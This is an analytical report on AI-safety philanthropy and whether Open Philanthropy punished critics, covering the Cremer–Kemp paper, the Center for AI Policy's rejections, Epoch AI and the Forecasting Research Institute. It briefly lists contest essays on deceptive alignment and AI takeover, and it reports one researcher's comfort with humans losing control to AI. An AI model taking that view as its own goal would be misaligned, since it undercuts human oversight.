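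Cremer and Kemp first object to how this approach defines its subject. It counts as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently keeps humanity from an enormously valuable future, even if nobody dies. A society that lived on indefinitely without industry would qualify. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see that as a catastrophe, so the definition contains a moral view that most people don't hold. They want researchers to study human extinction separately from the loss of one particular vision of the future.

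They also distrust calculations in which a huge possible future outweighs a tiny probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion:

10¹⁶ lives × 1/10¹⁰ = 10⁶ lives

By this calculation, the project is worth a million lives, more than a program certain to save 100,000 people today. But nobody can measure a probability that small, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

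Many researchers assume that nobody can stop a powerful technology for long, and they prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp also object to this, saying that nobody has properly explained why it would work better than bans or moratoriums. They think, for example, that an international convention against the military use of weather control held back research on it. One reader took them to be suggesting that stopping the development of human-level AI was an option too.

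They also worry that fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme measures. They criticize the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded and directed Cremer's own institute, FHI. Bostrom suggested that if technology makes it easy enough to destroy civilization, only very intensive surveillance and policing might prevent it. An authoritarian government could take over such a system.

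Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small and similar group of experts shouldn't decide which risks humanity takes. They think leaving the decision to such a group would be unfair, because everyone bears the risks, and unwise, because groups with varied ways of thinking can reach better judgments than abler people who all think alike. One remedy they suggest is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In the book chapter version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also object that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are adding to the danger.

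The paper calls for a wider range of funders. Cremer went further in the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, pay for critical work and give its members some control over how money is distributed. She wrote that it is "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst" when a few donors and their advisers direct a whole field. A commenter pointed out that only Open Philanthropy could break itself up, and that its donors had little reason to hand their money to people with different values.

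### The warnings before publication

The paper had gone through 28 versions by then, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. According to Cremer's post, many reviewers were helpful and argued with care, but others accused the authors of lacking rigor or having bad intentions. Some said that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it didn't dominate the field, and then tried to prevent publication, "largely out of fear" that the paper would offend important funders. They were often senior scholars, and they told the authors privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

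Cremer didn't name these people or explain how they had tried to prevent publication. She later said she wanted to protect their privacy and keep the discussion on the community that had produced such fears. She and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of arguments over whether to publish.

None of the reported warnings came from Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote in the post that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified, and she was more doubtful of them in a reply to Gertler. They had asked the worried scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to react badly, and found the answers unconvincing. Her experience with people there "in fact suggests the opposite".

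Cremer's complaint was mainly about the people between the funder and junior researchers. Some of them had influence over jobs and money and acted on the assumption that Open Philanthropy would punish criticism. She thought Open Philanthropy might be behaving perfectly well while these people did harm. A junior researcher could lose a mentor or a job over a paper that the funder would have been glad to see published.

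One commenter, Lukas, at first found the story hard to believe because the warning sounded like something "only cartoon villains would say". Another, Joey, replied that he had heard it several times from different people in effective altruism. Lukas then spoke privately with Cremer and was convinced that people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication over funding. He added that the incident arose from particular circumstances and that not every part of the movement faced the same pressure. His comments support Cremer's account, but he didn't report hearing the reviewers' side.

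One commenter suggested that some reviewers may have given such advice to protect the movement's income, rather than because they expected a funder to punish Cremer and Kemp. The commenter said that much of the movement's money came from a few rich people who trusted its best-known figures, so attacks on those figures might discourage other rich people from giving. A reviewer could have had that worry whatever Open Philanthropy thought of the paper.

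### How the funders replied

William MacAskill was among the first to respond. He was sorry that people had discouraged Cremer and Kemp and offered to fund or otherwise help anyone doing serious critical work on effective altruism or longtermism. He promised to consider suggestions by the end of January.

A grantmaker whom others addressed as Nick wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutes in his decisions. He hoped that saying so publicly would make other critics worry less about retaliation. He was probably Nick Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became head of the FTX Foundation around this time, so it isn't clear which funder's grants he meant.

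The next reply seems to have come from someone with authority at Open Philanthropy, though the surviving copy of the thread doesn't show the name. The writer agreed with Nick, was glad that Cremer and Kemp had published the paper, and thought it made some valid points. The writer also said that the people who had warned them that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and suggested making sure those people saw the comment. The head of EA Funds, a separate grantmaker, added that EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques.

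It was easy for these people to say this. None of them was deciding on an application from Cremer or Kemp in the thread, and program staff couldn't commit Moskovitz and Tuna to anything. But the replies were prompt and specific, and they would have made later retaliation embarrassing. They also contradicted the scholars' warnings about how Open Philanthropy would react, since the only known reaction was friendly.

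Gertler also thought the fears were unreasonable because Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of organizations working on AI, with hundreds of researchers, some of whom must already have written things it disagreed with. He had looked for a "smoking gun" over the years and found only vague accusations, though he admitted that he might be too trusting. His search could also have missed cases, since someone who gives up on a critical paper after a quiet warning usually leaves no evidence.

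An anonymous supporter of the paper wrote that openly disagreeing with the prevailing view would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant in the movement. Cremer said many people had thanked her privately but asked her not to link their names to the argument. In 2024, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, though he was talking about Open Philanthropy's own staff.

### Objections to the paper itself

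The most prominent critic, who posted as Rubi, thought the paper covered too much and relied more on assertion than argument. Rubi complained that it left out the case for differential technological development and the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had set out to list open questions, and that no other paper in the field had to rebut every possible counterargument.

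Another commenter checked some of the citations. Cremer and Kemp had written that democracies make war less likely, but the research they cited showed only that democracies seldom fight each other. Researchers dispute whether democracies fight less overall, and most studies find a very weak link or none. The weather-control example had a similar problem, because the cited source also described serious technical obstacles, so the research might have stalled without any convention.

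Several readers thought the paper was unfair to Bostrom, who had made a conditional argument and discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published his argument in a policy journal, with a box on its policy implications, and had promoted it to general audiences. She thought he shared responsibility for how readers would interpret it.

The researcher John Halstead objected to the section on tiny probabilities. He wrote that proponents of the techno-utopian approach had been the first to point out the problem and were doing most of the work on it. He also thought Cremer and Kemp's suggestion of ignoring risks below some probability threshold would rule out too much. In most US states, a single vote has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, so the same rule could imply that voting isn't worth the effort.

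These objections matter for funding because a grantmaker who agreed with them could turn Cremer and Kemp down on the grounds that their work was weak. Rubi argued more generally that researchers who kept producing bad criticism could fairly lose funding, but said this paper was well within acceptable limits and shouldn't cost Cremer and Kemp any. Other commenters doubted that funders could reliably tell bad work from work whose conclusions they disliked.

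Cremer and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism whom many effective altruists distrusted, also gave different accounts of how the paper was written. Torres later said they had co-authored a late version. Cremer recalled that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and that she joined in December 2020. By her account, the three then stopped working together, partly because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and partly because Torres had already published much of the material separately. She also admitted that they had considered how effective altruists would react to Torres's name.

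That history, rather than fear of funders, could explain some of the hostility toward the paper. But Cremer said the reviewers she described had known nothing about the early draft. Personal loyalty could also explain it, since the field was small and the paper criticized people many reviewers knew. Cremer noticed that the more strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism, the more negatively they reacted.

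### After publication

Cremer later reported that effective altruists had been "kind towards me" since the paper appeared, and that she saw more awareness of self-censorship. In forum comments as CarlaZoeC, she described meeting MacAskill and giving him a list of proposed reforms, including ways to spread funding decisions among more people. She followed up with concrete steps for testing some of them. He said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she never heard back. That was a disappointing response to someone he had publicly encouraged, but she wasn't asking Open Philanthropy for a grant; she had offered advice and suggested that they employ somebody else to run the project.

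Cremer returned to the subject in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She wrote that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". By then she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. If she applied for less of the movement's money after that, her own change of mind could have been the reason.

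Kemp was still at CSER in 2023, when he contributed to *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* with Beard, Cooke and colleagues. FHI closed in April 2024 after a long administrative conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, so its closure is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy treated the institute that had employed Cremer.

### Did the paper cost anyone a grant?

There is no known funding cut whose timing could be compared with the paper's date, and no known refusal that Open Philanthropy had to explain. Neither author seems to have said publicly whether they applied for its funding afterward. CSER apparently had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose. Its lack of funding from Open Philanthropy began years before the paper, although a disagreement about ideas could have contributed to it.

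Nobody has published how often researchers who held similar views but kept quiet about the funder applied for grants, or how often they succeeded. One commenter reported publishing several critiques of groups funded by Open Philanthropy while working at another group it funded, and didn't think the disagreement mattered if the arguments were good. This is only one person's experience, and the critiques were of grantees rather than Open Philanthropy itself.

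Nor does Open Philanthropy seem to have changed any policy because of the paper.

The evidence for a chilling effect is much better. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously, and others agreed with them only in private. Their story then gave people another reason to be careful. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a forum post from February 2023, listed the pressure on Cremer and Kemp among the reasons it was hard to trust promises to fund deep criticism. A later post, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, also used Cremer as an example of how the movement treats dissent. A researcher who knew the episode only from such accounts could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy had threatened Cremer, although she had said her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite.

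## The Center for AI Policy and other policy advocates who said they were turned down

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, apparently never had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had turned down its application by April 2025, before CAIP's director published a long criticism of the people who give out AI safety money. The case therefore shows how Open Philanthropy treated a policy group that had not yet attacked it.

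### A lobby for binding federal law

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Thomas Larsen was its first chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases, was its legislative director and later succeeded him. Its first money came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, the Lightcone funding round that Open Philanthropy had chosen not to pay for. The SFF later supported CAIP more than once.

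The group wanted a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, track the hardware used to build them and have emergency powers to shut down development. Developers would be liable for extreme harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. CAIP published a full draft bill in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on compulsory audits by private firms. It told Congress openly that it was worried about human extinction but, unlike MIRI, didn't ask for a halt to AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staffers met that idea with "blank stares".

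By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and never employed more than ten people full time. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe said naming the offices would break Washington's confidentiality norms, so outsiders couldn't check what may have been CAIP's best results.

### What the funders told CAIP

Raising money had been easy for CAIP in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe found that hiring someone took about 80 hours, while raising their first year's salary took about one hour. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. That May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, so Green-Lowe appealed to the public.

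He listed eight funders that CAIP had approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Someone from Manifund replied that they hadn't spoken with CAIP before and were happy to pass on donations to it. MIRI is a notable inclusion because it had its own disagreements with Open Philanthropy and no obvious reason to follow its lead.

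According to Green-Lowe, the funders said that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had told them CAIP wasn't a valuable opportunity. He didn't say which funder gave the last reason. The best clue is what an anonymous recommender for the SFF, which wasn't on the list, told CAIP: "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

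Open Philanthropy gave more specific reasons in a letter that Green-Lowe later published in full. The staff praised CAIP's thinking on policy and said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought. But they had doubts about its "political aptitudes" and didn't think it achieved enough that wouldn't have happened anyway. They also said they set an "especially high bar" for groups of CAIP's legal type.

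CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby without limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. The difference is large. Under the federal rules for 2026, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to an ordinary charity saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift really costs $658,750. For the same cost, a lobbying group would get only $658,750:

$1,000,000 ÷ $658,750 ≈ 1.5

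The lobbying group would have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. That justifies a higher bar, but Open Philanthropy didn't say how high its bar was or how far below it CAIP fell.

Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. Its grant listing shows $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "AI-related issue promotion". Outsiders who searched the grants treated this as support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress and focuses on more moderate bills than CAIP's. Open Philanthropy may have turned CAIP down because it disagreed with CAIP's approach and preferred the more moderate one. The letter points to a different explanation, since the staff respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted it could get them adopted.

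An Open Philanthropy employee had raised a similar point earlier, when CAIP was still new. Commenting in a personal capacity, the employee wrote that CAIP was doing good work and learning quickly but had "less of a track record" than some other groups. The employee was also enthusiastic about some advocacy projects that they didn't think Open Philanthropy should fund.

The other funders explained less. Longview said its donors could not fund all the promising policy groups it knew of. Macroscopic said only that it had talked to some advisers and decided against a grant. The LTFF had sent a form rejection in March 2024. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that CAIP did not seem to distinguish clearly between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity.

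Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy, also sought Open Philanthropy's support for a project to communicate the risks of AI. According to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks and then turned him down without a detailed explanation. Nothing in Green-Lowe's account suggests that Messner-Zidell had criticized the funder.

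### Whether the funders had good reason

A commenter whom Green-Lowe addressed as Neel thought the refusals were a reason not to donate. He argued that large funders usually know more about a group than the public does and have little to gain from publishing what they dislike about it, so small donors who rescue groups that every large funder has rejected will tend to pick weak ones. Neel also doubted that legal or political obstacles fully explained the refusals. If they did, he would have expected someone at a funder to say publicly that CAIP was good, as Eli Rose had done for Lightcone.

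The strength of this argument depends on whether the funders decided independently. Suppose a funder is twice as likely to refuse a weak group as a strong one. Four independent refusals, from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the LTFF, would multiply the odds that CAIP was weak by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If all four had relied on the same few people in Washington, the odds would only double. The SFF recommender's remark and the talk of third parties suggest that at least some of the opinions were secondhand.

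Another donor interpreted the same facts differently. He guessed that institutions were too nervous about political work, especially by a group that talked openly about extinction. After thinking about it overnight, he gave CAIP $10,000.

Larsen's departure in the spring of 2024, less than a year after he founded the group, may also have mattered. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to return to research and writing. One commenter suspected that the early money had come easily because donors knew and trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe agreed that the departure was the main reason for CAIP's troubles and complained that funders had relied on it "far too heavily".

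After CAIP closed, a former employee gave a more self-critical account. People who knew the funding world had said that CAIP's difficulties came more from its own shortcomings than from any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about what the group should do, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. The former employee still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, but didn't know of any that had dismissed CAIP without at least briefly considering it.

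The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of money and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for reviewing bills in confidence and supporting a grassroots network. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

### Green-Lowe's case against the grantmakers

Green-Lowe made his criticism in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He estimated that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already proposed plenty of good policies, but nobody was turning them into bills or persuading Congress to pass them. He listed eleven of these "orphaned" policies. CAIP's former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, though many of those grants are private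 and the true share could be several times higher.

The usual defense of this balance is that a bad research paper wastes money, while bad advocacy can do lasting damage by making AI a partisan issue or getting Congress to pass a flawed law that it never repeals. Some funders also worried that a weak group would take up staffers' time that might have gone to a better one. The former employee replied that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that a good meeting could make a politician more willing to attend the next. Representative Bill Foster, for example, attended a CAIP event and later went to others on AI safety.

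Green-Lowe thought funders preferred research because most of them had been researchers. To test this, he went through the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of people who seemed to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and the SFF. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had spent several years working in politics or government and had tried to win people over to a political position in at least one job. Policy research at a Washington think tank didn't count. People with two to four years of advocacy, or an unclear record, counted as half an expert, and people with about a year as 15% of one. He also gave some of them partial credit as researchers.

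| Background | People or open posts | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research, or recent graduates | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

That gives 19 ÷ 5, or 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The weights are arbitrary, and the close calls included jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled. Researchers would still outnumber advocates by 2.2 to 1 (16.5 ÷ 7.5) if all five close calls counted fully as advocates, and by 8.6 to 1 (21.5 ÷ 2.5) if they all counted as researchers.

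It is harder to show that this affected the grants. A field with three researchers for every advocate would probably produce grantmakers in about the same proportion, even if none of them favored their old profession. The census also left out the SFF's anonymous recommenders and the outside experts funders consult. Green-Lowe thought many of those experts were too junior, such as people on their first fellowship in Congress. He credited Open Philanthropy with hiring one real political expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned down CAIP.

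Green-Lowe also wanted funders to publish a scoring system. He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a housing program could earn up to 3 points for getting its clients health insurance and up to 8 for providing the apartments it had promised. Applicants could largely work out their own scores. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but had not said how much each one counted, and it said it judged proposals "holistically". Green-Lowe could match its letter to only about half of these criteria.

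One grantmaker objected that advocates would game the scoring system. If meetings earned points, a group could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if they explained why.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what to count. Green-Lowe himself wrote that AI governance gives funders almost no feedback, because either a catastrophe happens or it doesn't. An LTFF manager had once suggested to him a common unit, the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. To see how it would work, imagine that a strict law would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 micro-dooms, and that CAIP made it 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass. A second group makes a mild law 10 percentage points more likely to pass, but that law would lower the risk by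 only 0.1 points, or 1,000 micro-dooms:

strict law: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 micro-dooms

mild law: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 micro-dooms

The two groups score equally, but if CAIP's effect were really 0.01 percentage points, its score would drop to 10. No one can measure such small effects on Congress. The LTFF manager later concluded that making reliable estimates was very hard and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their judgment. Green-Lowe thought even a rough number would be better than none. At the least, a published estimate would have let him argue with Open Philanthropy about a particular figure.

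Some readers suspected a conflict of interest, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Karnofsky is married to its president. The person who raised this thought both men were sincere and meant a subtle bias rather than greed. CAIP's former employee thought it more likely that some influential people trusted the AI companies more than CAIP did.

### A complaint that came after the refusal

Green-Lowe published his series in May and June 2025, after Open Philanthropy had made its decision, so the series can't have caused the refusal. CAIP isn't known to have attacked the funder before then, but it had disagreed with the prevailing strategy from the start. Its launch announcement contrasted groups that were building up ideas and influence for later with its own plan to lobby for a law immediately. That disagreement could have counted against CAIP without any retaliation. The restriction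 on some right-of-center advocacy is a less likely explanation, because CAIP courted both parties.

His complaints could still affect a later application. He told private donors not to defer to Open Philanthropy unless it explained its methods, and urged readers to press friends who worked for funders to change those institutions. One grant manager warned him that complaining publicly might make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted. But the funders didn't cut off contact. He sent drafts of his last two posts to all five institutions a week before publication, and several people replied with corrections. CAIP's former employee later wrote that Open Philanthropy seemed open to proposals for an organization to train advocates. CAIP isn't known to have applied again, so it's unclear whether a second application would get a fair hearing.

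### The claim that Open Philanthropy held back policy outreach

In 2024, a policy commentator made a more serious accusation in a reply to Habryka's LessWrong comment about groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. The commentator claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. A group that is refused a grant can still look for money elsewhere, but blocking its efforts would mean trying to stop work that someone else might have funded.

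Akash, who had done that kind of outreach, probably wrote the accusation. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held in May and June 2023. The accuser didn't mention applying to Open Philanthropy, and no known grant or refusal connects them to it. They also gave no names or dates and didn't explain how the blocking worked, so nobody can check the claim or hear the other side of a particular incident.

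The writer expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The Open Philanthropy employee who praised CAIP had written something similar about advocacy in general, wanting people with long experience of Congress to meet staffers because a clumsy effort could backfire on everyone. This objection would have applied well to CAIP's first volunteers, but less so in 2025, when CAIP had three people in government relations who, according to Green-Lowe, each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill.

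The same commentator thought Open Philanthropy pressured people around it to "stay in line", partly by expecting them to check with others before acting. The commentator doubted that some of the best-known public warnings about AI would have appeared if the people behind them had been closer to the funder, and also thought Open Philanthropy had put too much faith in AI companies' voluntary safety policies. If the commentator was right, Open Philanthropy discouraged people because of what they wanted to tell Congress or because it doubted they could do it well, neither of which would be retaliation for criticizing the funder.

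The writer defended Open Philanthropy. They said choosing whom to back was hard because people who understood the technical dangers often knew little about policy, and experienced policy people often knew little about the dangers. Open Philanthropy's staff were also less certain than the writer that AI was heading for disaster, which made caution more reasonable to them. The writer credited the organization with building the field and helping to launch the careers of some leading policy people, especially in Britain. The writer also thought the blocking had become less severe and might in some cases have stopped people from doing harm.

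## Grantees who disagreed in public and kept their funding

Some groups have kept Open Philanthropy's support, or gained more of it, after publicly challenging its views on AI. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress, received its largest grant about 18 months after its director said he favored somewhat faster AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) won a prize and then a bigger grant after publishing forecasts that put the danger from AI much lower than Open Philanthropy did. No grantee has attacked Moskovitz or Tuna personally and then won a grant from Good Ventures.

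### Muehlhauser's defense

In November 2024, five months after the exits, Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as a growing number of misconceptions about his team's grants. Posting as lukeprog, he wrote that Open Philanthropy rejected the vast majority of proposals it saw, and that most of the explanations he had heard from outsiders were wrong. He said the staff often liked a proposal but thought someone else should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

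He also wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Grantees also disagreed with each other, and some promoted nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had funded "hundreds of people" who disagreed with it in a major way on basic premises, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all.

A practical reason to believe him is that a funder as uncertain as his team needs people who will tell it when it is wrong. The team was unsure how large the risk was, which dangers were worst and when they might arrive, so it had spent most of its money on developing talent and on basic research. It would learn little from research if it paid only for conclusions it already held.

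In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen call disagreement among early grantees "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Their example is a pair of papers on AI and biological weapons. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups, though neither paper was about the funder.

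Muehlhauser's warning about refusals also has some merit, because a group can lack money even when the staff admire it. He gave four reasons for this after the renaming, again posting as lukeprog. The group may want other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra plans may be worthwhile but fall below the funding bar. It may have received a grant recently, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to investigate. Sometimes a group doesn't want the money. Habryka recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, had avoided Open Philanthropy's funding for a while because of conflicts of interest, and an outsider could easily have mistaken this for a rejection.

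Outsiders can't check most of these explanations. One guess that Muehlhauser did address in detail, about right-of-center policy work, turned out to be exaggerated but partly true.

Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about what outsiders could once infer when Open Philanthropy rejected a grant. Habryka wrote that they could roughly assume most of the staff didn't think it was better than the grants they recommended. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true, because even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that until late 2023, staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them considered much better than average. If Muehlhauser is right, a critic could lose a grant that most of the staff wanted without anyone intending to punish them, and one person's resentment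 could also affect a decision more easily.

The claim about hundreds of people is hard to interpret without knowing how many dissenters applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people who reject the funder's premises apply for money and 300 get it, while 5,000 people who accept the premises apply and 1,500 get it:

dissenters: 300 ÷ 3,000 = 10%

others: 1,500 ÷ 5,000 = 30%

The funder could truthfully say that it had supported hundreds of dissenters, even though they were only a third as likely as other applicants to get funding. The gap might come from weaker proposals, from the disagreement itself, or from both. Muehlhauser gave no success rates, so most of the evidence has to come from named cases.

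### The example he linked

Muehlhauser linked to one example of a funded dissenter without naming it. A grant to Princeton University fits the description, though nothing confirms that he meant this one. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a project led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to build a test of how well AI can do AI research. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical of many claims about AI, including predictions that it will destroy humanity.

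It's unclear whether the award came before or after the book. Narayanan also won it through an open call for ways to test AI agents on realistic tasks. Staff could want such a test, and judge him able to build it, without agreeing with him about how dangerous AI is. The grant fits the claim that skeptics can get money for useful work, but it is weaker evidence that they can get money to argue for their skepticism.

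### Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a better test because its funding record covers more than four years and some of its staff said openly that they wanted AI to advance faster. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine payments from Coefficient Giving, including those made when it was called Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Public disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | – |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | – |
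| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | – |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | – |
| December 2024 | – | Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch, rejects several common assumptions about AI risk |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | – |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | Epoch's director says he supports faster development, and three employees leave to start an AI company |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | – |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | – |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | – |

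Barnett gave his views in comments on Muehlhauser's posts. He was willing to accept a noticeable increase in AI risk in exchange for faster progress. He was also "largely comfortable" with humans losing control to AI, with some caveats, and saw the wish to keep humans in charge as an arbitrary preference for our own species. He doubted that making AI share human values was very important for preventing a catastrophe. He disagreed strongly with the program, whose main concerns include humanity losing control of AI. Epoch received $8.5 million four months later.

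By April 2025, the director, Jaime Sevilla, had described how his views had changed. He still took the risks seriously, but he had become more skeptical after two years of watching society respond to AI, taking part in risk evaluations and seeing the technology develop more gradually than he had expected. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about the concentration of AI development in a few hands, and he wondered how ordinary people would keep their wealth over the very long term. He favored slightly faster development because he wanted his parents and friends to benefit from AI while they could. He was nervous about this position and called his beliefs "brittle".

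That month, Barnett and two colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. The news angered many effective altruists, who had thought of Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe. One forum commenter asked whether Epoch should offer to return unspent money to donors who had given before its views changed. Another thought the departures had made it harder for a safety funder to justify supporting Epoch. Others replied that Epoch had never promised to take a side and had produced the research its donors paid for.

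Coefficient Giving had a convenient reason to stop funding Epoch, but Epoch lists about $26.1 million from it between March and October 2026, compared with $21.8 million over roughly the previous three years. The October award may cover several years, so the annual increase could be smaller than it looks. Still, this record is hard to reconcile with a policy of dropping groups whose leaders doubt the danger.

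Sevilla explained that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its own forecasts. Two senior people there had praised Epoch's paper on how quickly AI algorithms improve because they could use the results directly. He said Epoch had complete editorial control, and that he had turned down topics Open Philanthropy's staff suggested when he didn't think the topics were right for Epoch.

Epoch's data are useful whether or not one expects a catastrophe, so a grantmaker can disagree with Sevilla about the risk and still want the data. The Center for AI Policy was in a weaker position because it was asking for money to carry out its strategy, and a grantmaker who doubted the strategy had little other reason to fund it. Epoch's case is evidence against the view that grantees generally lose funding for disagreeing, but advocacy groups may still lose funding this way. The case provides little evidence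 about retaliation, because neither Barnett nor Sevilla was attacking Open Philanthropy or its donors.

### The forecasters who won a prize

FRI studies how to make better predictions about important events. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy supported planning work by FRI's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. From June to October 2022, FRI ran a tournament in which experienced forecasters and specialists estimated the risks to humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy didn't specifically fund the tournament. The forecasters were much less worried about AI than the specialists were, and the debate did little to bring their views closer. Open Philanthropy later recommended $6,305,675 over three years for FRI.

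Open Philanthropy gave FRI $75,000 for its report on the results. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records two grants in February 2025 totaling $10,080,000 over three years, which raised the institute's support by 60%, from about $2.1 million a year to $3.36 million. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists the same award, so the donors didn't block it. Part of the money was for more research on estimating risks to humanity's survival, the subject of the earlier, unwelcome results. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,071,000 for a panel of experts to forecast AI's progress and economic effects.

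FRI was an unusually easy critic for Open Philanthropy to reward. It had organized the tournament and reported what the participants thought, without accusing the funder of wasting money or demanding that it change course. But the results threatened the case for spending so much on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy still publicized them and funded more such research.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

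The prize to FRI came alongside a contest that Open Philanthropy had launched in March 2023 to find new arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Of 135 entries, six won a total of $225,000. Berger and Oehlsen later described FRI's award as the contest's top prize, but it had been announced as a separate award.

| Prize | Essay | Main point |
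|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Quintin Pope | Human evolution is a poor guide to whether AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to make it safe |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by David Wheaton | AI is unlikely to hide harmful goals from the people training it |
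| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen | AI that learns to imitate people probably won't destroy humanity |
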